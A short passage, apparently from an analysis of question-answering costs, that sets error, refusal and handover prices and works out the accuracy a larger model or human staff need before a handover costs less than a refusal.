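where *L* is the error price, *r* the refusal price and *k* the cost of the handover, all in units of a right answer. At 5 cents a question, a larger model has to be right on just over 72% of group C. At $5 a question, staff have to be right on 92%. Above $7, a handover costs the company more than a refusal even if the staff never make a mistake. For someone paid $60 an hour, that limit is seven minutes per question.
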